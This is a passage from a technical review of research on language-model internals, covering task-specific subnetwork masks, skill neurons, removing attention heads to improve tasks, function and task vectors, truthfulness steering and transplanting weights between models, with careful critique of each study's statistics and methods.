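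This answers the objection for coarse masks, but not for masks with an entry for every weight, which can store far more information. The shuffling test of Gao and colleagues doesn't answer it either, because shuffling a finished mask would also ruin one that had learned the task from the data. The relevant test would be to train a new per-weight mask on a reset BERT.

A large gap between pretrained and reset models shows that the pretrained weights contain useful material, but it doesn't show that the original model used those weights together as a unit. By removing the weights around them, the mask may produce a computation that never took place in the full model. This matters to an auditor who wants to use the subnetwork to learn how the original model works, but not to someone who only wants a working subnetwork.

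### Keeping the skill neurons

Another approach is to pick out neurons that appear to carry a skill and keep the others fixed. In *Finding Skill Neurons in Pre-trained Transformer-based Language Models*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) started with prompt tuning. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and trains a few extra vectors, called a soft prompt, placed in front of the input. They then tested how well each neuron's activation at the soft prompt's positions predicted the right answer.

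For a task with two possible answers, they took a neuron's average activation over the training examples as its baseline. Anything above the baseline counted as a prediction of one answer, and anything below as a prediction of the other. If the resulting accuracy is $\text{Acc}$, the neuron's predictivity is

$$\text{Pred} = \max(\text{Acc},\ 1-\text{Acc})$$

A neuron that is wrong 90% of the time is as informative as one that is right 90% of the time, because one can reverse its prediction. The researchers used the best position in each soft prompt and averaged over five separately trained prompts.

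The best neuron in RoBERTa predicted the sentiment of film reviews with 91.6% accuracy, almost the same as the whole model with its tuned prompt (91.8%). But the neuron cannot classify a review alone, because its activation depends on the earlier layers and shows the result of their computation.

Wang and colleagues also looked for such neurons in a randomly initialised model. With random prompts, its best neurons scored 52.8% on sentiment, compared with 78.1% for those in the pretrained model and 50% for guessing. On news topics, the random model's neurons scored 62.7% and the pretrained model's scored 96.0%. On a set of tweets with three possible labels, however, the two models did equally well (48.3% and 48.2%), so for that task there is no evidence from this comparison that pretraining produced the neurons.

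To see how much of the model a task needs, the researchers kept the top 2% of neurons active in nine of RoBERTa's twelve layers and fixed the other neurons in those layers at their baseline activations. The fixed neurons' contribution is constant and can be computed in advance, so the model shrank to 66.6% of its original size and ran about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast. With newly tuned prompts, accuracy fell from 91.8% to 89.3% on sentiment and from 76.8% to 70.0% on natural language inference. It changed by at most one point on the two topic tasks.

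A few feed-forward neurons can therefore be enough for a simple classification task, provided that much of the rest of the model still contributes. Here, all the attention heads and three complete layers were still working, and the fixed neurons still supplied their average output. In ablation terms, this is sufficiency under replacement by the average, a weaker condition than sufficiency with everything else set to zero.

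### Task experts need a new prompt

Yang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Unplug and Play Language Models*, used a similar idea to switch one model between tasks. For each task, their system stores a soft prompt and a list of neurons, which they call a task expert. When a request arrives, the system loads the prompt, runs only the listed neurons, and then restores the full model.

To build an expert, they first tune a prompt on the whole model. They then score each neuron by the absolute value of its activation times the gradient of the model's output, much as in attribution patching. This step needs only 20 examples. They remove the lowest-scoring neurons from the feed-forward blocks and tune the prompt again on what is left. They search over removal rates in steps of 5% to find the highest rate that lowers accuracy on validation data by no more than one percentage point.

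On five tasks, prompt-tuned BERT averaged 81.0% both before and after the removal, with an average removal rate of 52% and a 1.5-fold increase in speed. Fine-tuned BERT averaged 88.0%. The highest removal rates are less impressive than they look, because a model can lose many neurons without getting worse at a task it never learned. The system removed 65% on a paraphrase task where BERT scored 68%. About two thirds of the pairs in that dataset are paraphrases, so a model that always answered "paraphrase" would do about as well. On the two sentiment tasks, where BERT scored about 89%, the removal rates were 37% and 38%.

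The selected neurons could do the task only with a prompt trained specifically for them in a second round of prompt tuning. Without that round, accuracy fell from 89.2% to zero on one sentiment task and from 88.7% to 48.3% on the other. Guessing would score about 50%, so the zero presumably means that the model no longer produced either of the permitted answer words.

A prompt of 20 vectors with 768 numbers each has 15,360 trained numbers, far fewer than BERT's 110 million parameters, but the adaptation consists of both the prompt and the selection of neurons. Even after the researchers removed half the neurons and tuned the prompt again, their scoring method beat random choice, whereas selecting neurons by activation or gradient alone did not.

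### From BERT to generative models

BERT's tasks favour subnetworks because the model only has to choose among a few labels, so damage to its grammar or general knowledge may not show. A generative model has to produce a whole text one token at a time, and each mistake becomes part of the input for the next token. Suppose a subnetwork picks an acceptable token 99% of the time and cannot recover from errors. It would finish a 200-token answer without an error only 13% of the time, since 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13. At 99.9%, it would succeed 82% of the time.

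Another obstacle is that a mask with a score for every weight has as many numbers to train as full fine-tuning, which means billions in newer models.

Researchers have used masks on newer models, but usually in combination with another method. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) applies them to generative language models after full fine-tuning, removing weights to improve the result. The mask therefore supplements fine-tuning rather than replacing it.

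*Rethinking Fine-Tuning* (2025) is closer to the original idea. It trains masks on the frozen weights of vision-language models. One version uses masks of zeros and ones, which need only a small file for each task. The other uses soft masks, which can weaken a connection by any amount without reversing its sign. The soft version consistently outperformed full fine-tuning on the tasks tested. But soft masks take far more space because they store a continuous number for every weight. They also adjust the strength of the model's parts instead of only choosing among them.

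*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (2025) uses a separate network to predict, from an instruction, which parts of a language model to run. This network can pick one subnetwork for a whole task, with no further training for that task. On translation, these subnetworks scored on average 4.8 BLEU points higher than an ordinary model with 3 billion parameters (BLEU measures overlap with human translations). On mathematics and coding, using one subnetwork for the whole task worked almost as well as choosing a new one for every input. This is strong evidence that part of a generative model can do a task well. But the researchers trained the language model together with the predictor, so unlike an ordinary pretrained model, it had learned to work in parts.

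In *Keep what you need*, Genova, Esling and Hurlin (2025) followed the BERT recipe more directly, but with audio models. They froze the weights, trained masks with a size penalty, and extracted compact subnetworks for single tasks. Such audio models turn a recording into features for another program, so they also don't have to generate long answers.

The BERT results have therefore only partly carried over to generative models. Masks are useful in these models, and a model trained to do so can run a different part of itself for each task. The strongest claim is that a small set of unchanged weights from an ordinary pretrained model can generate good text with everything else switched off. This claim has much less support than the equivalent claim about classification.

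## Can switching off a few attention heads improve a task?

Removing a few heads is much less demanding than keeping only a small part of a model, because everything else keeps running. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, found that removing a single head from BERT or a translation model usually caused no significant loss. Kovaleva, Romanov and colleagues (2019), in *Revealing the Dark Secrets of BERT*, reported that disabling some heads made BERT better at its tasks. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, disabling all 12 heads in the first layer raised the score by 3.2 points. They disabled a head by making it attend equally to every token, so it still passed on an average of the text.

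In October 2026, Nguyen and colleagues asked how general this effect is. Their question, which they call capability enhancement localization, is whether a given model has a small set of heads whose removal makes it better at a given task without fine-tuning.

### Searching for heads that get in the way

The search tests removing each head alone, then every pair and triple of the ten most promising heads. It selects the head, pair or triple with the largest gain on the discovery set. Ties go to the option that turns fewer right answers into wrong ones.

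The search tests only 120 of the about 31.7 million possible triples of heads in SmolLM3, a small open model with 576 heads. It will usually miss heads whose removal helps only when they are removed together, such as two heads that have the same harmful effect. Nguyen and colleagues therefore note that a failed search would not prove that a model has no such heads.

### How large are the gains?

The experiments tested three models, each with about 3 billion parameters, on four tasks: short calculations (Arithmetic), yes/no questions about a passage (BoolQ), choosing a plausible continuation of a text (HellaSwag), and short programming problems (MBPP). The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after removing attention heads.

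| Task | Held-out questions | SmolLM3 | Qwen2.5-3B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 1,000 | 70.4 → 83.5 | 89.5 → 90.9 | 68.0 → 74.3 |
| BoolQ | 3,270 | 82.6 → 84.9 | 80.2 → 82.4 | 78.7 → 81.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 75.8 → 77.1 | 75.0 → 76.7 | 71.6 → 73.8 |
| MBPP | 500 | 50.4 → 52.0 | 60.4 → 62.2 | 47.8 → 53.0 |

Accuracy rose in all twelve cases, by between 1.29 and 13.10 points. The largest gain, for SmolLM3 on arithmetic, eliminated 44% of the model's errors. The choice of which three heads to remove holds almost no information about arithmetic, so the ability must already have been in the weights, and the removed heads were interfering with it. They may have disrupted the calculation itself, or only how the model wrote down the answer.

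Some of the smaller gains could be luck. If removing the heads changed the results on $d$ questions, and each change was equally likely to be for better or worse, the net gain would typically be within about $2\sqrt{d}$ of zero. On MBPP, SmolLM3 gained 8 problems and Qwen gained 9, which would be hard to explain by chance only if no more than about 16 and 20 of the 500 results changed, respectively. Qwen's gain of 14 on arithmetic would be hard to explain by chance only if no more than about 49 of the 1,000 results changed. Nguyen and colleagues don't report error bars or how many results changed, so these three gains are uncertain.

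Llama's gain of 26 programming problems is more convincing, since about 170 of the 500 results would have to change before a gain that size could plausibly be due to chance. The gains on BoolQ and HellaSwag are at most 2.54 points, but the test sets are large, so each gain amounts to between 70 and 215 questions. These gains would be hard to explain by chance even if more than a third of the results had changed. All twelve changes were positive, which is also some evidence against chance, since this would happen once in 4,096 times if each change were equally likely to be positive or negative.

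A real gain in accuracy does not always mean that the model understands the questions better. On BoolQ, a model can score higher by changing how often it says "yes", much as Qwen1.5 improved on medical questions when it stopped answering "maybe". The researchers report only overall accuracy, which is not enough to rule this out.

### Why would training leave a harmful head in place?

A trained model can contain heads that cause errors, even though training adjusts every weight to reduce them. Nguyen and colleagues show how this can happen in a very simple attention model with three heads, trained on two conflicting tasks.

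The inputs use three random numbers, $U$, $V$ and $W$, each equal to 1 or −1. In task A, the model receives $(U, V, 0)$ and should answer $bV$, so it should ignore $U$. In task B, it receives $(U, 0, W)$ and should answer $aU + cW$, so it needs $U$. The model's prediction turns out to be a weighted sum of its three inputs, with weights $w_0$, $w_1$ and $w_2$. Its average squared errors on the two tasks are

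$$R_A = w_0^2 + (w_1 - b)^2, \qquad R_B = (w_0 - a)^2 + (w_2 - c)^2$$

Training on both tasks equally can set $w_1 = b$ and $w_2 = c$ exactly. But task A requires $w_0 = 0$ and task B requires $w_0 = a$, so training settles at $w_0 = a/2$.

Suppose $a = 2$, $b = 3$ and $c = 1$, so that the trained weights are 1, 3 and 1. Suppose also that one head supplies all of the weight for $U$ and none of the other weights. The table shows what happens when $U$, $V$ and $W$ are all 1.

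| | Right answer | Whole model | Without the head for $U$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 | 3 |
| Task B | 2 + 1 = 3 | 1 + 1 = 2 | 1 |

Removing the head cuts the squared error on task A from 1 to 0 and raises it on task B from 1 to 4. These errors don't depend on the values of $U$, $V$ and $W$. The total error rises from 2 to 4, so it made sense for training to keep the head, even though removing it is better for someone who cares only about task A.

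This depends on one head holding the weight for $U$. Training fixes only the total weight across the heads, which could be split in many ways. If each head supplied a third of every weight, removing one would leave weights of 2/3, 2 and 2/3. The squared error on task A would then rise from 1 to about 1.44, because the model would lose part of the useful weight for $V$ as well.

According to the first theorem, gradient descent concentrates each feature in one head, provided that the random starting values are small enough and the training steps are not too large. A head's share of a feature's weight is $ov\tanh(qk)$, where $q$, $k$, $v$ and $o$ are trained numbers. Near the start, each of the four changes at a rate roughly proportional to the product of the other three, so growth is very slow at first and then accelerates sharply. For each feature, chance determines which head accelerates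 first. That head soon removes most of the error that drives learning, so the others never catch up.

The second theorem gives the probability that this produces a useful removal. Each of the three features is equally likely to be in any head, independently of the others. $U$ is therefore in a different head from both $V$ and $W$ with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9, and removing its head then has almost exactly the effects in the table. Improving task A only requires $U$ and $V$ to be in different heads, which has probability 2/3. If $U$ and $W$ share a head, removing that head harms task B even more.

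The theorems show that a perfectly trained model can contain a head that is harmful for one task. Nguyen and colleagues do not claim that this explains their results on language models, and it may not. Their simple model must give $U$ the same weight in both tasks, whereas a language model can often identify the task from the prompt and adjust the weight. A language model also represents far more features than it has heads, so switching off a head is likely to remove useful features along with harmful ones.

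Heads may also do harm even when tasks don't conflict. *Specialization of softmax attention heads* (Sagitova, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a model whose heads must find the one meaningful token in a sequence of noise. The heads all learn the same average signal early in training and specialise only later, but some remain redundant or poorly specialised. These heads add noise to the output because a head's attention weights must add up to one, so they can't all be zero.

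In their setting, letting heads switch off depending on the input works best, while a fixed adjustment to each head's output can remove only part of the noise. If the same is true of language models, permanently removing a head would give only some of the possible benefit. The two explanations also imply different side effects. Removing a head should harm a conflicting task if the head serves that task, but should harm nothing if the head only adds noise.

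### Earlier cases in languages, facts and mathematics

Before this work, researchers had found that removing heads could help in more specific situations. Held and Yang (2022), in *Shapley Head Pruning*, looked for heads that help with one language and interfere with others. They fine-tuned XLM-R, a multilingual relative of BERT with 144 heads, on English examples of natural language inference. For each of 15 languages, they estimated every head's Shapley value, which is the average change in accuracy from switching the head on, taken over different sets of other active heads. They then removed the four to nine heads per language whose values were clearly negative.

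Accuracy rose in every language, by 1.6 points on average, and the gain was statistically significant in 12 of them. Removing the same number of randomly chosen heads lowered accuracy in every language except Swahili. One head helped with Swahili but hurt the other 14 languages, which resembles the conflict in the two-task model.

Their largest gain was in labelling parts of speech in Chinese, where removing 18 heads raised accuracy from 50.2% to 62.6%. But removing 18 randomly chosen heads also raised accuracy, to 55.3% on average, so about two fifths of the gain did not depend on choosing the right heads. Nguyen and colleagues report no test with random heads, so it is unclear how much of SmolLM3's improvement in arithmetic depends on which heads they removed.

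Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, studied what happens when a text contradicts a fact the model has learned, for example by giving the wrong capital for a country. They identified "memory heads", which favour the learned answer, and "context heads", which favour the one in the text. They then switched off one kind or the other, usually about 5% of all heads, or 60 of the 1,200 in GPT-2 XL.

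In Llama 2 7B, removing context heads raised the share of answers about capitals that came from memory from 46.3% to 98.1%. Removing memory heads instead raised the share that came from the text from 53.7% to 97.4%. A prompt telling the model to rely on the text raised it almost as much, to 96.6%. But a prompt telling the model to rely on its memory lowered the share of answers from memory to 36.0%.

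Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization*, tested this on mathematics problems by removing one head at a time from four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Removing one head from the smallest model raised its accuracy on counting and probability by 16 percentage points. However, they picked the best head using the same problems on which they measured the gain. The test set, MATH500, has only 38 counting and probability problems, so the gain was six problems. If each removal changed the results on seven of the problems at random, the best of the 48 heads they tried in this model would have a 95% chance of gaining at least five.

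The next experiment is better evidence, because it used separate test questions. A small system, trained on 1,500 problems, predicted which heads to remove for each new question. The model then answered the question several times, with a different head removed each time. In nearly every comparison, this produced at least one correct answer more often than removing random heads or using the standard method of sampling varied answers. A question counted as solved if any answer was right, so in practice someone would still need a way to recognise the right one.

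### Side effects and unstable roles

Removing a head that helps with another task should make the model worse at that task. Nguyen and colleagues could have checked this by running each altered model on the other three tasks, for which they already had test sets, but they report results only for the task they were trying to improve. It is therefore unknown whether the version of SmolLM3 that is better at arithmetic has become worse at programming or reading.

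Results from the earlier cases suggest that the effect of removing heads on other inputs varies widely. When Held and Yang removed the heads that interfered with English, accuracy in Swahili fell by only 0.1 points. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested Jin and colleagues' method for making models rely on memory, including on factual questions with no misleading text. On those questions, removing heads lowered the accuracy of Gemma 2B, a small Google model, from 78.1% to 61.2%. It lowered the accuracy of Llama 2 7B by only about two points and raised that of Llama 3 8B by two.

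Li and colleagues also found that a head's effect can reverse when the prompt changes. Using prompts with a single false sentence, they ranked Gemma's heads by how much removing each one made the model favour the answer in the text. When they replaced that sentence with a coherent paragraph arguing for the false answer, removing two of the top four heads made the model favour the remembered answer instead. Removing more heads also did not always help more. With the misleading paragraph, the model gave the remembered answer a probability of 0.03. This rose to 0.12 when they removed the head whose removal helped most and to 0.24 when they removed the top three, but only to 0.14 when they removed the top ten. This is probably because removing an early head changes the input to later heads, which may then no longer do the harm that justified removing them.

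In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) measured how stable heads' roles are across training runs. They gave each head a gate between 0 and 1 that scales its output, and trained the gates on a task while the model's weights stayed frozen. A head counts as interfering if its gate stays low even when training also rewards open gates. They repeated this ten times with different random starting points, for four Llama models and three kinds of task. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, one of the models that Nguyen and colleagues later used, about half the heads interfered in at least one run. At most 0.1%, or about one head out of 672, interfered in all ten.

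This doesn't contradict the gains from removing up to three heads, because the gates change hundreds of heads at once, and a head can interfere in one combination but help in another. It suggests that a head is usually harmful only in a particular setting. A head that hurts arithmetic in the intact model may stop hurting it after someone removes other heads to improve programming, so combining the two selections could be worse than either alone. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not established whether their search would select the same heads with a different sample of discovery questions.

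### Larger models and simpler alternatives

All the models in their experiments have about 3 billion parameters, which is small by 2026 standards. Jin and colleagues saw benefits in models of up to 13 billion parameters, but only for conflicts between memory and context. A larger model has more capacity to keep conflicting tasks separate, so it may have fewer harmful heads, but it may also have more heads that add noise.

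Nguyen and colleagues also don't compare removing heads with using a better prompt or a little fine-tuning. They measured SmolLM3's arithmetic score in its "non-thinking" mode, where it answers without first writing out its reasoning. Turning reasoning on might raise the score by more than 13 points without any search.

Light fine-tuning would be a natural comparison because it could use the same discovery questions. For SmolLM3, the search goes through 2,000 arithmetic questions 741 times, which is about 1.5 million evaluations. Training on a question takes roughly three times as much computation as evaluating it, so one round of fine-tuning on all 2,000 would take about as much computation as 6,000 evaluations. The search therefore needs roughly 250 times as much computation as one round of fine-tuning, although it uses less memory and its result takes only a few bytes to store.

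## Can a capability be switched on, or copied from another model?

Removing a head helps only if that head was interfering with the task. Researchers have also tried adding either a signal that makes a model use an ability it already has, or weights from another model that does the task better.

### Storing a task as a vector

A few examples in a prompt can show a model what to do without any instructions. After "hot → cold, up → down, big →", it will probably write "small". The model has to represent the task somewhere between the examples and the answer. In 2023, two research groups independently copied this representation from one run into another, and the model then did the task without seeing any examples.

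Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the attention heads that carry the representation. They ran a model on 100 prompts for each task, with ten examples in each prompt, and averaged every head's output at the last token. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, so that "hot" might be paired with "night", and ran the model again while replacing one head's output with its average from the correct prompts. The head's score is the resulting rise in the probability of the right answer $y$:

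$$\text{score}(a) = f(\tilde{p} \mid a := \bar{a}^t)[y] - f(\tilde{p})[y]$$

Here $\tilde{p}$ is the shuffled prompt and $\bar{a}^t$ is the head's average output on task $t$. If the model gives "small" a probability of 0.10 after shuffled examples, and 0.16 when one head's output is replaced with its average on the antonym task, that head scores 0.06.

The researchers averaged the scores over many tasks and kept the highest-scoring heads, which were 10 of 448 in GPT-J and 100 of 5,120 in Llama 2 70B. The function vector for a task is the sum of these heads' average outputs:

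$$v_t = \sum_{a \in A} \bar{a}^t$$

To use the vector $v_t$, one adds it to the residual stream at the last token of a new prompt, about a third of the way through the layers. Scoring the heads in GPT-J took about 200,000 runs (448 heads, 18 tasks and 25 shuffled prompts per task), but this is done only once per model. After that, computing the vector for a new task, which is a few thousand numbers long, requires only example prompts for that task.

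The same heads serve every task. They carry information about which task to do, and other components do it, so the heads are not a subsystem for any one task, such as antonyms or translation. Two findings support this. Adding the vector in the last layers, where little computation remains, has almost no effect. The vector also works for antonyms, which it could not do by simply turning one word's representation into another's. Adding it to "big" would then have to give "small" and adding it to "small" would have to give "big", which is possible only if the vector is zero.

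Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, copied the whole residual stream vector instead of selecting heads. They put an unrelated word, such as "plum", after the examples and saved the vector at the final arrow in a middle layer. They then ran the model on just a new word and an arrow, and overwrote the vector at the arrow with the saved one. Their "task vectors" are activations, unlike the weight differences that have the same name.

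### What a vector can activate

Todd and colleagues focused on six simple tasks: giving antonyms, capitalising words, naming capital cities, translating English words into French, forming past tenses, and forming plurals. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers.

| Model | No examples | No examples, vector added | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
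| GPT-J (6 billion parameters) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20 billion) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 70B | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

These figures cover only questions that the model answered correctly when it had ten proper examples. A score of 57.5% therefore means that, with the vector, the model answered a little over half of those questions correctly. Results varied a lot between tasks. With no examples in the prompt, GPT-J scored 83.2% with the vector on capital cities but only 19.7% on past tenses.

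The vectors also work in ordinary sentences. GPT-J completed 'The word "daily" means' with "every day" when no vector was used, and with "tous les jours" when the French vector was. Sometimes it went on to translate the rest of the sentence, so the vector's effect was broader than the one-word task in the examples.

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models on 18 similar tasks. With a vector inserted in place of examples, the models kept about 80% to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. With neither, they got 10% to 20% of answers right. The vector also outweighed conflicting examples in the prompt. When the examples showed how to give the next letter of the alphabet but the vector came from a capitalisation task, the model capitalised the letter 77% of the time.

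All of these tasks are simple, and Hendel and colleagues used only one-token answers. They list both as limitations. Selecting a task such as "translate this word" is very different from what a vector would have to do to make a model better at writing a legal argument.

Inserting a vector also fails on some simple tasks. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that an inserted vector works like a single worked example, blended from all the original ones. In the simplified transformer they analysed, one example lets the model build only a rank-one matrix $W$, whose outputs are all multiples of one vector. Suppose the task is to map $x$ to $y$ and $y$ back to $x$, so that $Wx = y$ and $Wy = x$. Then $x$ and $y$ must both be multiples of that vector, so $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying $W$ twice gives $c^2x = x$, so $y$ can only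 be $x$ or $-x$.

They found the same weakness in Llama 7B. With the vector, the model changed lower-case letters to capitals 91% of the time and capitals to lower case 99% of the time. When the task was to switch each letter to the opposite case, the model scored 100% with ten examples but only 55% with the vector, because it often wrote the right letter in the wrong case. The antonym task also requires changes in both directions, but there the model scored 73% with the vector, not far below its 83% with examples. Dong and colleagues attribute this to opposites behaving roughly like $x$ and $-x$.

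Combining vectors has had mixed results. Todd and colleagues took the vector for "give the capital of the first country in the list", added the one for "copy the last item" and subtracted the one for "copy the first item". With the resulting vector, GPT-J named the capital of the last country 60% of the time, compared with 32% when it was given ten examples of that task. With a vector built the same way for translating the last word into French, it scored 6%, compared with 45% when it was given examples.

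It is also unclear how well the method works on newer models. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) reports that function vectors worked mainly at the colon just before the answer, and that attempts to use them without examples failed on Google's Gemma 3 models.

### Which heads carry the effect?

Before function vectors, induction heads were the leading explanation of how models learn from examples in a prompt. These heads copy whatever followed an earlier occurrence of a pattern, so they continue A B C A B with C. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads in twelve models with up to 7 billion parameters. They scored heads for function vectors on 26 tasks, then measured the effect of ablating heads on 19 others.

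In seven of the models, the top 2% of induction heads and the top 2% of function-vector heads did not overlap. Ablating induction heads did some damage, though less than ablating function-vector heads. Because some induction heads also have fairly high function-vector scores, the researchers also ablated induction heads while sparing the top function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, this did about as little damage as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still did a lot of damage, and the difference grew with model size. In models with saved training checkpoints, many function-vector heads had started out as induction heads.

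The choice of examples affects what these heads produce. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that a prompt's function vector is close to a weighted sum of the vectors for its individual examples. They also found that the heads attend more to examples that fit only one task. For example, "A → A" could mean either "copy the letter" or "capitalise it", whereas "b → B" rules out copying. Unambiguous examples are therefore probably better for building a function vector.

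Not all heads that respond to a task help with it. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, gave three small models four pairs of digits, each labelled A or B according to a hidden rule, such as whether the digits add up to more than 7, and asked them to label a fifth pair. Some of the heads that responded to the examples' labels pushed the model towards the right answer, while others, which Wang calls cancellers, pushed it away. Switching off the cancellers raised accuracy on new prompts by 2.4 to 6.8 percentage points in all six combinations of model and rule family.

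However, the models initially scored only 55% to 61% on this task. Always giving the more common label would have scored about 61% on one family of rules and 71% on the other, if every rule and pair of digits was equally likely. Some of the gain may therefore come from giving that label more often. The heads' roles also changed with the task, as in the earlier work on removing heads. One group of cancellers supported the right answer on the antonym task. Wang selected heads by a different method from Todd and colleagues, and did not test whether leaving out the cancellers makes a better function vector.

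The selection method may also become simpler. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) ranks attention heads by how much their output on a task's prompts differs from their expected output on general text, which avoids testing every head separately.

### Steering selected heads towards true answers

Adding vectors can also change how a model answers questions without changing the task. The best-known early example is *Inference-Time Intervention* (2023), in which Li, Patel and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. For each of the 1,024 heads in LLaMA-7B, they trained a small classifier to predict from the head's output whether an answer was true. The classifier for the best head was 83.3% accurate, while many others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

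They chose the 48 heads with the most accurate classifiers. For each one, they found the direction $\theta$ from its average output on false answers to its average output on true ones, and shifted its output that way at every token the model wrote:

$$x' = x + \alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's output along that direction, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the shift. Li and colleagues settled on $\alpha = 15$, and a shift of fifteen standard deviations probably takes the head's output far outside its normal range. The shift is the same for every input, so it can be stored permanently in the model's bias terms, the constants that each layer adds.

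On Alpaca, a version of LLaMA-7B fine-tuned to follow instructions, the score rose from 32.5% to 65.1%. This score multiplies the share of true answers by the share of informative ones, because a model could otherwise get a perfect score by always replying "I have no comment". In LLaMA-7B itself, shifting only the selected heads raised the score from 30.5% to 42.3%, while shifting every head raised it only to 35.4%. Accuracy also rose by 1.5 to 4.7 points on three other sets of questions.

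The shift made the models worse at predicting ordinary web text. In Vicuna, another fine-tuned version of LLaMA, the loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36 nats, which roughly halves the typical probability of the correct next token. Selecting heads improves the results of this simple method, but random heads worked just as well in Wang and Veitch's later test with optimised edits. The improvement is therefore poor evidence that the selected heads are where a model represents truth.

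### Copying weights from a similar model

A vector can only activate abilities a model already has. One way to add a missing ability is to copy weights from a model that has it. Yoon, Yoo and colleagues (2026) call this model transplantation in *Beyond Learning*. They tried it on two pairs of small models: Microsoft's Phi-3-mini and its successor Phi-3.5-mini, and Google's Gemma-2-2B and its instruction-tuned version.

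The method works on linear layers, each of which is a single weight matrix with any bias that goes with it. A transformer layer contains several of them. The researchers first check that both models have linear layers with the same names and shapes. They then run both models on the task and record the average size of the numbers in each linear layer's output, ignoring their signs:

$$a_m(t) = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d} |h_{m,j}(t)|, \qquad s_m = \mathbb{E}\left[\,|a_m^{*}(t) - a_m(t)|\,\right]$$

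Here $h_m(t)$ is the output of linear layer $m$ at token $t$, a vector of $d$ numbers. The star marks the donor, the model that supplies the weights. If the average size of the output's numbers is 0.9 in the donor and 0.5 in the recipient, the difference is 0.4. The score $s_m$ averages these differences over tokens and questions. Yoon and colleagues copy the $K$ highest-scoring linear layers from the donor into the recipient, replacing its own.

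This score is a weak guide to which linear layers matter for a task. It compares only the sizes of outputs, so an output of (1, −1) in one model and (−1, 1) in the other would count as no difference. Even when the difference is large, the task may not depend on that linear layer. Yoon and colleagues report no comparison with copying randomly chosen linear layers, so it is unclear whether the score selects anything useful.

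They describe the transplanted parts as highly localised, but some transplants are large. Phi-3-mini has 128 of these linear layers, so $K = 64$ replaces half of them and $K = 128$ replaces all of them.

### From three correct answers to six

The reported gains include a rise in accuracy between the Phi models from 6% to 12%, but the test had only 50 mathematics problems, so this is a rise from three correct answers to six. The test also cut answers off after 32 tokens, although the prompt asked the models to solve each problem step by step before giving a final answer. Most solutions would not have reached the answer by then, so the alteration may only have made the model answer sooner. The table gives the number of correct answers out of 50 at each token limit.

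| Recipient ← donor | Token limit | Recipient | Donor | After copying | Best $K$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 ← Phi-3.5 | 32 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 16 |
| Phi-3.5 ← Phi-3 | 64 | 8 | 10 | 10 | 16 |
| Phi-3.5 ← Phi-3 | 128 | 8 | 15 | 13 | 64 |
| Phi-3.5 ← Phi-3 | 256 | 17 | 17 | 18 | 8 |
| Phi-3 ← Phi-3.5 | 512 | 18 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| Gemma tuned ← base | 32 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 128 |
| Gemma base ← tuned | 64 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 32 |
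| Gemma base ← tuned | 128 | 3 | 11 | 5 | 64 |
| Gemma base ← tuned | 256 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 64 |
| Gemma base ← tuned | 512 | 3 | 15 | 7 | 64 |

At 512 tokens, the fairest of these limits, copying gave Phi-3 two more correct answers, enough to match its donor. At 256 tokens, copying gave Phi-3.5 one more correct answer.

Yoon and colleagues also chose $K$ on the same questions they used to measure the gain. At each limit, they tried five values and reported the one with the highest accuracy. They chose the donor model on these questions too, and they describe no held-out set. If copying did nothing, and each of the five altered models independently had a 6% chance of solving any given problem, the best of the five would still get six or more right about a third of the time.

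The largest relative gain, 2.33 times, is Gemma's rise from three correct answers to seven at 512 tokens, compared with the donor's 15. Gemma gained at each of the three longest limits, so copying probably transferred something. But the base model got five correct answers at 32 tokens and only three at 128 or more, which suggests that it often failed to give its final answer in the required format. Instruction tuning teaches a model to follow formatting instructions, so the copied weights may have improved Gemma's formatting more than its mathematics.

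In eight of the ten comparisons, the altered model did no better than its donor, and in the other two it was ahead by one or two questions. The donor has the same size and design as the recipient, so running the donor would usually be simpler. Transplantation would make more sense if a new version of a model were better overall but had become worse at one task, a use that Yoon and colleagues suggest. The altered model would then have to keep the new version's other abilities, but Yoon and colleagues measured only mathematics.

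### The donor's training

Function vectors and transplantation both adapt a model without gradient descent, but the ability comes from different places. A function vector has a few thousand numbers and works on questions the model could already answer when given examples, so the ability must already be in the model. Transplanting sixteen of Phi's linear layers copies hundreds of millions of trained weights, so if the model that receives them gets better at mathematics, the improvement may come entirely from what the donor learned.

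Yoon and colleagues call their method training-free, which is true only for the person doing the copying. Microsoft had already done the extra training that turned Phi-3 into Phi-3.5, and Google had already instruction-tuned Gemma. Transplantation saves training when a suitable donor model is freely available, but otherwise someone has to train one first.

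## Why do a model's parts resist clean separation?

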